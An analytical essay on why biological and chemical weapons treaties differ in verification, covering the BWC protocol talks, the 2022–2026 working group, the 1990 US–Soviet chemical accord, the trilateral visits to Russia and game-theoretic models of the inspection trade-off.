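An unverified ban relies heavily on a country's own people to expose cheating, which works better in some countries than in others. The CIA kept a small stock of toxins in defiance of Nixon's order, and a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. The Soviet parliament could not have held such a hearing, and 17 years passed after the treaty was signed before a senior Soviet scientist left the country and talked.

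It is harder to say whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union sooner. Biopreparat had a civilian explanation for most of what it did, and its managers would have had time to prepare for a visit. But they would have had to hide the work of tens of thousands of people at every inspection. Inspections would at least have made the programme more expensive and probably smaller.

### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

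In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was feasible. The group examined 21 possible measures. Some, such as satellite monitoring and reading scientific journals, needed no access to a site, while others involved on-site interviews, sampling or permanent monitors. The experts concluded in 1993 that no single measure could determine whether a country was complying, but that several together could help.

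A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites capable of making a biological weapon, and one of them is doing so. Inspectors who visit the guilty site suspect it half the time, and they wrongly suspect one in twenty of the innocent sites they visit. If they visit every site, they will have about 50 false suspicions and at most one correct one, so each suspicion has about a 1% chance of being right.

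In this example a suspicion is ten times as likely at the guilty site as at an innocent one. Each further check that works independently and also raises suspicion therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by ten:

odds of guilt after n suspicious checks = (1 ÷ 999) × 10ⁿ

If two such checks both raise suspicion, the chance of guilt is about 9%. If a third does too, it is about 50%, which would justify a serious investigation. However, a guilty site will raise suspicion in all three only one time in eight, so requiring several suspicious results makes an accusation more reliable but lets more cheats through.

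The parties thought VEREX's answer was encouraging enough to start negotiating. From January 1995 an Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol, a separate agreement that would add legally binding verification to the convention. Progress was slow. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) recorded 38 new working papers at its session that March. By 2001 the draft was full of square brackets, which diplomats put around words they haven't agreed on. That spring the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with his own compromise text of about 210 pages.

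Tóth's text would have created an inspectorate modelled loosely on the OPCW. Governments would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some other sites. Inspectors would have made random visits to declared sites, with the host deciding how much they could see. A party could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site, declared or not, but a majority of the organisation's council would have had to approve it. A challenge inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it, so the biological version would have been much easier to block.

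### The American rejection

George W. Bush's government reviewed Tóth's draft soon after taking office. On 25 July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft and that no amount of redrafting would fix it. About fifty governments had just spoken in favour of completing the negotiations.

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. Biological work goes on in universities, hospitals, breweries and drug companies, and a government could make weapons at a site it had not declared. Visits to declared sites might give false reassurance. He also said the protocol would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". Foreign inspectors at a biodefence laboratory could learn which diseases American soldiers had no protection against. At a drug company they might learn how it grew its products,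 and a stray sample could contain a microbe that had taken years to develop.

The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls. Iran and several other countries wanted it to limit Western restrictions on sales of biological equipment, and the United States thought those restrictions did more good than the protocol would.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it didn't need to catch every cheat. It would still make cheating harder, because a government planning a secret programme would have to keep its declarations consistent, coach its staff for visits and accept some risk of an investigation. UN inspectors in Iraq had shown that persistence could help expose such a programme. In the early 1990s they found purchases that no civilian purpose could explain, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But those inspectors had far greater powers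 than the protocol would have given anyone, so their success supports strong inspections more than it supports Tóth's text.

The supporters had a good case on company secrets. Chemical firms had been under OPCW inspection for four years and used managed access to protect their processes. Drug companies already let government regulators examine their plants in detail before a medicine goes on sale. But those regulators don't bring inspectors from rival countries, and the American drug industry never supported the treaty as the chemical industry had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. It opposed random visits throughout the talks.

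The biodefence objection looked different after *The New York Times* described several secret American projects in September 2001. In one, a government team bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ plant to see whether anyone would notice. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, and they may well have been right. But the United States had left it out of its annual reports, and Americans would have been alarmed to discover a similar plant in Iran.

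Critics also pointed out that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits and investigations that the United States now dismissed as too weak. The United States was probably right that the protocol would often fail to detect cheating by a determined government, but in 2001 the only alternative was no verification. It instead proposed tougher national laws and better UN investigations of suspected attacks, neither of which would have revealed much about a secret programme like the Soviet one.

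Russia, China and Iran also had objections, so Tóth might have failed even with American support. Russia wanted definitions and quantity thresholds that Western governments saw as loopholes. The other countries could not simply carry on without the United States, because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus and a protocol that didn't cover the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less.

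Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001, but the attacks didn't change the US government's position. On the last day of the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the president of the conference suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from collapsing. From 2003 the parties met annually to discuss subjects such as laboratory security and national laws, but they didn't negotiate on verification.

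### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The review conference of December 2022 met during Russia's war in Ukraine, a few weeks after Russia's complaint to the Security Council, but still set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said the conference had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, including verification, annual reports, scientific advice and help for a country under biological attack. The group is also designing two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms. One would review new science for the parties, and the other would organise the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X. Each appeals to a different set of governments, so the negotiators have advanced the two texts at the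 same pace.

The conference hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. It didn't, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that December. CBW Events is the newsletter of Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings since 2006. The parties' annual meeting the following week could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure. It was scheduled for three days but adopted its report on the first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

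The group met again in February and August 2026, working through a draft in which green text had formal agreement, yellow text had only informal agreement, and everything else was still open. On the first morning of the August session, a delegation objected to turning the first yellow paragraph green. Others followed, and the chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, ended the day early by suggesting that everybody go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

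The rest of the week went better. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports the support unit's calculation that 93.5% of the text was green or yellow by the end. This figure makes agreement look closer than it was, because it measures the amount of text and the hardest disputes can be over a few words. Even green paragraphs are provisional, because no party has to stand by any of them unless all the parties accept the whole report.

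| Subject | What the parties disagreed about | Position after the August session |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Whether importers can challenge a refusal to sell | Partly agreed |
| Verification | What a future group may discuss, and whether its results could be legally binding | Scope almost all agreed |
| Annual reports | New items to report, including Russia's proposal on military laboratories abroad | Agreed |
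| Trust fund for cooperation | Whether donors that aren't parties, such as the European Union, can pay in | Open |
| Scientific advice | Who picks the experts, and how often they report | Mostly agreed |
| Decision-making | When consensus is required, and what the annual meeting may decide | Set aside on the first day |

The oldest dispute is over export controls. Governments that buy biological equipment see a refusal to sell as a breach of Article X, while sellers insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help somebody make a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative described the issue as still "deeply contested" after the session. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues explain that without a protocol each party can interpret Article X for itself, so the two sides have no shared standard for what it requires.

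On the last day, delegates argued at length over whether national export rules should be consistent with "the Convention" or with "the Convention, including inter alia Article X". The United States, France, Germany and Japan objected to the longer version because it singled out one article. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted it because that part of the report was about Article X. India, which had helped draft the sentence, pointed out that "inter alia" already means "among other things". The United Nations transcript shows the chairman siding with the shorter version, but the delegates did not settle the wording.

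Verification caused less trouble that week, mainly because the draft would only set up another working group to discuss it, not create inspections or an inspectorate. Delegates were negotiating what that group could discuss. The Netherlands found a compromise by borrowing the structure of Article I, so the discussions could cover prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India wanted any arrangement to treat all parties equally. Even if the parties adopt the whole report, laboratory inspections will still be some years away.

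The American position has changed since 2001, though perhaps less than it seems. According to SIPRI, the United States invited other countries at the UN in 2025 to join an initiative to monitor the convention with AI. During the August session, it also held an event with Germany on AI tools for implementing the treaty. The event's description on the UNODA website separated practical near-term uses from more ambitious ones that would need better models and more data. Such tools could plausibly compare annual reports with scientific papers and trade records, which the four people in the support unit can't do by hand, but the tools would not give anyone the right to enter a suspicious building.

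Most delegations broadly supported the draft. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention. But the United States also had not agreed to several points, including the trust fund. The United States and Iran both asked for more time on the same paragraph, and they accepted a revised version that afternoon.

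The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with the report still unfinished, and the delegates have until 11 December to settle everything that remains. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they adopt the report, it goes to the review conference in 2027.

Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and the parties would be back where they were in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. The Protocol has no Article X to argue about, but it covers only the use of biological weapons, so it could help with investigating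 attacks but not with secret programmes. If the group does agree, Meyer wants the 2027 conference to put its decisions into effect at once, because the next conference isn't until 2032.

### Whether the norm works by itself

Guthrie argues that the convention is stronger than it looks. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. Since the treaty has no inspectors, that credit would have to go mostly to the norm, the shared belief that no decent government makes such weapons. Countries boast about nuclear weapons, but no state today claims a right to biological weapons or admits to having them, even when the evidence is strong.

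Since the convention took effect in 1975, there is firm evidence of state programmes in only three countries, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. The Soviet Union and South Africa were full parties, while Iraq had signed but did not ratify until 1991. The US State Department's recent compliance reports also accuse Russia and North Korea of having programmes now, which both deny.

However, this list includes only the programmes that outsiders found out about. They took well over a decade to learn the size of the Soviet one, which was about as large as such a programme could be. A programme of a few dozen people in an ordinary research institute would be far easier to hide, and without inspectors, nobody can say how many of these there have been.

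The short list may also reflect how little most armed forces wanted biological weapons. The United States and Britain gave up theirs before there was a treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that. The Geneva Protocol bans the use of both chemical and biological weapons, yet Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, and Syrian government forces continued making chemical attacks after Syria had joined a treaty with inspectors. The most likely reason governments have used chemical weapons more often is that they found them more useful, since chemical weapons work within minutes and roughly where soldiers aim them.

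Low military value can't be the whole explanation either, because Soviet leaders would not have spent so much on weapons they thought were worthless. The norm against biological weapons also lowers their military value. A government that has to keep its weapons secret can't easily threaten anyone with them, since a threat works only if the enemy knows about them. It can't train its army openly or hire the best scientists without risking a defection. Because of the norm, Yeltsin's 1992 statement about the Soviet program was an admission of wrongdoing, and Russia and the United States still accuse each other of violations.

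The norm probably does some good, but it has mostly had to restrain governments that weren't strongly tempted. When a government wanted biological weapons badly, as the Soviet government did in 1973, the norm led it to hide its programme but not to end it. How well the norm holds in future therefore depends partly on whether the weapons stay unattractive. In his message to the delegates, Guterres said that new technology is making "the destructive capability of biology more accessible". OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sent speakers to brief the delegates on the same subject in August. Easier access matters most for terrorists and poor states. For a well-equipped army, the bigger change would be a weapon it could aim and control, because that would remove much of the reason Nixon had for giving up American biological weapons.

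## What the number of capable states explains

The number of capable states is one explanation for the differences between these treaties. If only a few states can make a weapon, they can agree on limits for each other, and each can enforce the deal by threatening to stop complying. If many states can make it, no state can watch or punish all the others, so they need the same rules for everyone and a central body to apply them.

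New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention fit this pattern well, but they are a weak test of it because they are also the cases that make the idea attractive. Attempts by a few powers to deal among themselves with weapons that many states could make are a better test. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this with chemical weapons in 1990, and the United States, Britain and Russia tried it with biological weapons in 1992.

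### Why retaliation works better between two states

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to achieve things all their members want. Each member benefits whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. A state that keeps a secret arsenal while its neighbours disarm is free-riding on their restraint.

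In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) applied the problem to governments, which have no higher authority to hold them to their promises. Two governments that expect to deal with each other for years can play tit for tat, each keeping its promise as long as the other does and answering cheating with cheating. This is harder with more governments. They need more time and information to find a deal, and the group is more likely to include one that cares little about the future or can't control its own officials. Retaliation between two governments hurts only the cheat, but in a group of 20, a state that answers cheating by breaking the rules itself also harms 18 others that did nothing wrong.

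A made-up example shows that the weak point is the threat to abandon the treaty if a state cheats, not the number of states. Suppose a state loses 3 units of benefit a year by giving up a weapon, and its restraint gives every state, itself included, 2 units a year. If two states comply, each gains 1 a year (2 × 2 − 3). A state that cheats gets 1 more than it would by complying in the first year, then loses 1 every year once the other has abandoned the treaty. If 193 states comply, each gains 383 a year. A state that cheats still gets only 1 more in the first year, but it loses 383 a year if all the others then abandon the treaty.

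In theory, then, the bigger group has the stronger deterrent, but nobody would believe a threat by every member to abandon the treaty over one violation. When Syria gassed civilians after joining the chemical convention, the other parties suspended its vote rather than start making nerve agents themselves. Oye proposes agreed rules with collective enforcement, so that the group can punish one violator without wrecking the arrangement for everyone.

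Mutual checking also gets more complicated as numbers grow. If every one of n parties checks every other directly, the number of relationships is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

If the parties to a treaty inspected each other, two parties would have one inspection relationship, the nine nuclear-armed states would have 36, and the 193 parties to the chemical convention would have 18,528. With a shared inspectorate, each party needs only one relationship, so the convention's total falls to 193. The 18,528 figure exaggerates the burden, because states such as Fiji and Malta have little reason to inspect each other. If only the eight states that declared chemical stockpiles inspected each other, there would be 28 relationships. But many more states could make chemical weapons, and nobody can say in advance which pairs of them will become enemies.

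Theorists of institutional design have since predicted that as more states are involved in a problem, they will hand more tasks to a central body and each will have less control over the result. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude from historical cases that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree. Statistical evidence is harder to find. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, used the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, but chose not to divide them into bilateral and multilateral ones because that would have assumed that the number of states matters.

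### The chemical accord of 1990

By the late 1980s the two superpowers held most of the world's chemical weapons, but other countries were making them too. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy more than 80% of the American stockpile if the Soviet Union made matching cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. Under a worldwide treaty, the United States would destroy 98% in the first eight years, and the last 2% only once every country capable of making chemical weapons had signed.

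Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the bilateral *Agreement … on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990) on 1 June 1990. It required both countries to stop producing chemical weapons once it took effect. Each would begin destroying its stocks by the end of 1992, destroy half of them by the end of 1999, and hold no more than 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. Each would keep inspectors at the other's destruction plants and judge for itself whether the other was complying.

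Equal ceilings and reciprocal inspections were ordinary terms for a deal between two rivals. They did nothing about other countries' chemical weapons, so Article VI tied the deal to the worldwide convention that diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. Both governments promised to try to get "all chemical weapons-capable states" to join the convention. Eight years after it took effect, each government would have cut its stockpile to 500 tonnes, a little over 1% of what Russia later declared. The convention's parties would then hold a special conference to decide whether enough countries had joined for the two governments to eliminate what remained.

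Under a side statement, this conference could decide to eliminate the last stocks only if a majority voted for it, including every state present that had declared its chemical weapons before the end of 1991 and joined the convention promptly. The United States and the Soviet Union both intended to qualify, so each could have vetoed giving up its own last 500 tonnes.

Each government forwarded the accord to the other negotiators, the Americans in a letter to the Conference on Disarmament dated 12 June 1990. The idea of a reserve was poorly received because it would have let a few countries keep a weapon for years that everyone else had to forgo, much as the NPT does. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported in May 1991 that the American position was extremely unpopular among the delegates and that only the Soviets had endorsed it.

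That month, in *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) gave up the reserve and committed the United States unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the convention taking effect. He also renounced any use of chemical weapons from that date, even in retaliation, and proposed that parties refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with states that stayed out. Negotiators finished the convention 16 months later. It set the same reporting and inspection duties for states with chemical weapons and states without them.

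The bilateral accord never took effect. *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Khripunov and Parshall, 1999) describes years of mutual suspicion, during which the Russian military delayed the data it owed and did little to help bring the accord into force. After Russia ratified the worldwide convention, its government thought the accord had lost much of its relevance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Funding CW Demilitarization in Russia*, the two countries had no legal basis or timetable acceptable to both for destroying all their chemical weapons until the convention took effect in 1997. In this case, a treaty with many parties succeeded where one with two parties had failed, contrary to the idea that smaller groups reach agreement more easily.

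The accord stalled, but it could still contribute to the convention because the two governments had designed it that way. A memorandum they signed in Wyoming in September 1989 took its definitions from the draft convention, and their trial inspections were to follow the draft's procedures. Negotiators from 39 countries were already at work on the convention in Geneva and could use the superpowers' promises and practical experience. But the two powers couldn't set unequal terms for the other countries, which is good evidence that the number of capable states matters.

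### The biological visits of 1991 to 1994

The American and British effort on Soviet biological weapons began when Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev about the secret programme, which the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had described in 1989. Gorbachev invited their experts to visit. David Kelly (2002) gives a detailed account in *The Trilateral Agreement*. He was a British microbiologist who went on all the visits, so he knew what happened at the sites, though he was hardly neutral.

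The experts visited four institutes of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian front, in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms of the visit had given the Soviet side time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

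The Soviet Union wanted visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland. The team saw old equipment from the programme President Nixon had ended in 1969 and claimed that the United States was keeping a biological weapons capability in reserve.

In September 1992 the three governments agreed on more formal terms for the visits. Their statement, published in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), allowed visits to any non-military biological site in Russia "at any time", with sampling, interviews and video recording. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. A working group would arrange visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis".

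By April 1994, American and British experts had visited five non-military sites under the agreement, as a minister told the UK Parliament (1994). The first visit was to observe a Russian inquiry at Pasechnik's old institute, but the foreign observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. At three of the other sites, the experts found signs of past weapons work, such as chambers for testing germs as an airborne mist and space for weapons-filling lines, but no conclusive proof. The Russians also defined each site narrowly, and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere.

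The return visits caused trouble in the United States. In February 1994 Russian inspectors went to two Pfizer sites, one of them a former wartime anthrax plant in Indiana. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly doubts that the visits endangered those secrets, but says the drug industry's reaction contributed to the American rejection of the biological verification protocol in 2001.

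Russia never opened its military sites. The three governments met twice in 1994 to discuss the rules, and the United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their past programmes. Russia gave one too at the second meeting, but it fell well short of what the other two expected. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who didn't answer, and the process ended.

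Only three parties were involved, so large numbers can't explain this failure. Reciprocity, supposedly the strength of small groups, contributed to it. The United States and Britain wanted to investigate Russia as a suspect, while Russia wanted an exchange between equals. The Western governments had ended their offensive programmes decades earlier, so Russian inspectors visited drug companies and old test sites looking for something comparable.

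The Western governments also had little to retaliate with. In the chemical talks both sides had stockpiles to bargain with, but the United States was not going to resume making germ weapons in response to Russia locking a laboratory. Its other options were diplomatic or financial pressure, and it had more urgent things to ask of Russia in the 1990s. Kelly thinks the three governments lacked the collective resolve to continue.

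Even if a visit succeeded, there was no wider inspection treaty that could use its results. The chemical negotiators in Geneva had a draft that included inspections, but the biological convention had none, and talks on a protocol to add them began only in 1995. The visits did shape British proposals for that protocol and helped train some of the inspectors who later went to Iraq. But they could not have settled the larger problem, because many countries besides Russia could make biological weapons.

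### Similar numbers, different inspections

Numbers are a poor guide to whether a treaty has inspectors.

| Original membership aim | On-site inspection | No on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | INF Treaty, START I, New START | SALT I, Moscow Treaty |
| As many states as possible | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |

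The same two powers made every agreement in the top row, so their number can't explain why only some of those agreements had inspections.

The biological convention poses another problem for the theory. Because many states could make the weapon, the theory correctly predicts equal rules, but it also predicts that states would want a central inspectorate. Instead, the two superpowers wrote a draft without one in 1971, and the others accepted it.

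The NPT shows the opposite pattern. Few states could make a nuclear weapon in 1968, yet the treaty relies on a central inspectorate, and its rules are unequal. A defender of the theory could reply that the treaty was meant to restrain every state that might become capable, a much larger group than the existing holders. That seems fair, but it makes the theory easier to fit to any result unless the analyst decides beforehand which states to count.

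The unequal rules are easier to explain. In 1968, most non-nuclear states could not build a bomb quickly, so a threat to stay out of the treaty carried little weight. India, which had a serious nuclear programme, refused to sign. In Geneva in 1991, far more of the governments that objected to a superpower reserve could have made chemical weapons themselves. A state's bargaining power seems to depend on what it could build if the talks failed, which supports counting capable states instead of treaty parties.

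### Usefulness, timing and stigma

A weapon's military usefulness may matter more than how many states can make it. Scharre and Lamberth call usefulness the most important influence on whether states want arms control, though governments also weigh how horrible a weapon is. Military usefulness explains fairly well why governments banned chemical and biological weapons but only capped nuclear ones. Khripunov and Parshall write that both Washington and Moscow had come to consider their chemical weapons militarily irrelevant. Many observers also took the 1991 Gulf War as proof that conventional firepower was enough against an enemy with poison gas.

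A weapon's usefulness is less obviously connected to whether its treaty includes inspections. Governments might insist on inspections only for weapons they were reluctant to give up, which is roughly what Britain argued when it separated biological from chemical weapons. But by 1992 the two largest holders of chemical weapons didn't much want them either, and they still agreed to a large inspectorate, probably because they were thinking of other countries. Iraq had found gas useful, so a promise from its government meant little without inspections.

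Timing explains more about inspections than the number of capable states does. Moscow rejected foreign inspectors during the talks on SALT I and the biological convention, and began accepting them in 1986. The INF Treaty, START I and the chemical convention all followed within seven years. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the chemical negotiators realised in early 1992 that they had limited time before governments lost interest. The NPT fits this pattern even though it had inspectors in 1968, because it didn't oblige the Soviet Union to admit any.

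Good timing wasn't enough, though. The trilateral visits failed even though they took place in the same few years as the breakthrough on chemical weapons, under a Russian president who had admitted to the Soviet programme. In 2001 the United States turned down inspections, so Soviet secrecy can't be the whole reason the biological convention lacks them.

Stigma, the sense that a weapon is shameful, helps explain the bans. Gas horrified people in the First World War, and governments outlawed its use in 1925. But stigma did not stop the major powers from stockpiling gas for decades afterward. It also cannot explain why only the chemical convention has an inspectorate, since biological weapons are at least as shameful as chemical ones.

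My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it picked a single winner, because these causes overlapped.

 Usefulness does best at explaining which weapons governments were willing to ban, and timing at explaining when Moscow let inspectors in.

### The form of the bargain and the power to wreck it

The number of capable states is more useful for explaining what kind of bargain is possible. Two powers can agree on rules for their own arsenals without involving anyone else. When many states can make a weapon, a few have trouble keeping it for themselves, as the superpowers found when they tried to keep a reserve of chemical weapons.

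The number of capable states also affects who can wreck an agreement. Either party can end a two-party deal, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. With many capable states, a government may be able to wreck an agreement just by not joining. Under Bush's offer of 1989, any capable state that refused to sign could have kept the United States from destroying its last chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside the convention, so the American reserve might still exist if Bush hadn't dropped his condition that every capable state sign.

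Once states have joined, the voting rule matters as much as their number. Negotiators on biological weapons work by consensus, so one government can block the rest. In *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, Rissanen (2002) saw no sign that the majority would take the unusual step of voting after the verification talks collapsed in 2001. The parties to the chemical weapons convention did vote in 2018, and Russia could not block the decision.

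However, a vote can't make up for the absence of a country that the treaty needs, as the biological weapons protocol needed the United States. More votes or fewer parties also wouldn't have helped Kelly's team in Russia, because every site they visited could have served either peaceful or military purposes.

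## What dual use explains

When a site could serve either civilian or military purposes, inspectors have to look closely to tell which, and they may learn other things that can compromise the inspected state's security. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models this transparency–security trade-off mathematically. Vaynman and Volpe then asked which technologies make it worst.

### A deal without inspections

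Two rivals could in principle save the cost of an arms race by agreeing in advance to the settlement it would lead to. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let the other side inspect it, and they ask why states so often refuse.

The model has two states, one that might secretly build a new weapon and one that watches for it. In each period they divide something worth 1 unit, such as influence over a disputed region. If the watching state expects the other to arm, it can attack or build up its own forces, and either counts as a damaging conflict that ends the bargaining. Under a deal, the watched state stays unarmed and gets a larger share in return.

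The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.2 |
| W | What the watched state could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon | 9.5 |
| V | What it can expect if the other state catches and punishes it | 3.5 |
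| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain by having a deal | 1 |
| τ | Chance that the watching state detects a period of secret work | To be found |

A deal without inspections is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A period of secret work immediately lowers the watched state's payoff by k. The work succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth W − V more to the state than getting caught. δ discounts this gain because it comes a period later.

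The left side is what the watched state risks by cheating. The surplus S is the most the watching state can offer as a reward, and it withdraws the reward if it discovers the cheating. The work may succeed, with probability λ, and the cheating then comes to light because a newly armed state has every reason to show off its weapon. If the work fails, the watching state may still detect it, with probability τ. The total chance of discovery is λ + τ(1 − λ).

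With these numbers, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.34, and the risk is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) = 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal therefore holds if τ, the chance of detection in each period, is at least about 31%. At that rate, a state that kept going would still finish its weapon undetected about one time in four, but those odds are too low to make cheating worth starting.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If W − V is 4 instead of 6, a 9% chance of detection is enough. If the surplus is only 0.5, the required chance rises to 73%. A ban can therefore need closer monitoring than a cap, because a state's first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far more than its hundred-and-first. A single hidden weapon is clearer proof of cheating under a ban, but the watching state also needs a better chance of finding it.

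Dual use lowers τ because satellites and spies are less likely to detect a weapons plant that looks like any other factory. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect deals without inspections to work better for warships than for cyber weapons of similar importance.

### How inspections can sink a deal

Suppose satellites and spies give only a 20% chance of detecting cheating. The two states then need inspectors to raise that chance above 31%. If inspectors learned only whether the watched state was cheating, some level of access would always be enough to support a deal, however tempting the weapon, and detection would never have to be perfect.

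Real inspectors also learn where the air defences are and how well the army maintains its equipment. The watching state can use this in a war, so a deal with inspections has to meet a further condition. If X is what the watching state could expect from a conflict after using what the inspectors learned, the condition is:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The right side is everything the two states can share over time, which is 10 units here. The left side adds up what each could get by breaking the deal. The watching state could attack using its new information, and the watched state could shut out the inspectors and arm openly. The 1 at the start is the current period's unit, which they have already divided. If the left side is more than 10, no division will keep both states in the deal.

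In the example, X can be at most about 6.1. Without inspections, the watching state would expect 5.5 from a conflict, so inspections can raise that figure by only about 0.6 before the deal collapses.

Suppose each extra ten percentage points of detection improve the watching state's prospects by 0.2 and worsen the watched state's. A deal is possible with any detection chance from about 34% to 51%. The minimum has risen from 31% because inspections leave the watched state weaker in a fight, which makes the weapon more valuable to it. If each extra ten points improve the watching state's prospects by 0.6 instead, no amount of inspection will produce a deal, because access becomes too dangerous at about 30%, below even the original minimum of 31%.

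Only one state in the model might arm, but in the paper's appendix Coe and Vaynman let both arm and get much the same result. A severe enough trade-off for either state rules out an agreement.

Something like this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, while also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Saddam had good reason to be suspicious, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

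Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the United States and Iraq would have made a deal and avoided the 2003 war. That is probably too confident, because it assumes the United States would have left Saddam alone once it was sure about his weapons. Removing him had been official American policy since 1998.

The talks between the two world wars are better evidence, because the same governments dealt with several kinds of weapon at once. They limited battleships in 1922 without inspectors, since a battleship takes years to build and spies could easily find out about it. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspectors would see how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised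 to help defend France against Germany, and France might have lost confidence in that promise if it had known.

Inspection was possible, and the Allies had been doing it in Germany, where many of the 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. British and French officials thought it worked, although Vaynman and Volpe cite one firm, Rheinmetall, that produced artillery under the guise of railway work. But Germany had lost the war and had little choice about what the inspectors saw.

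Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The INF Treaty instead opened only one Soviet missile factory, Votkinsk. The scanner at its gate could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

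A neutral inspectorate can also avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying, so that other states learn nothing they can use in a war. Both sides have to trust the inspectorate, though. The IAEA and the OPCW depend on that trust, and Iraq's experience gives governments a reason to withhold it.

### Measuring dual use

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from artillery to drones. They divided some into periods because the technology had changed so much, which brought the total to 29 episodes. They left out components such as semiconductors because states have never seriously tried to limit these by arms control treaty, and counting them as failures would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

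The study grades distinguishability as high or low on four attributes:

- Physical properties. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks.
- Development. Military and civilian versions may need the same equipment and methods, or quite different ones.
- Deployment. An army may keep a technology in places and units where no civilian would use it.
- Conversion speed. The faster a civilian product can become a weapon, the less time outsiders have to notice.

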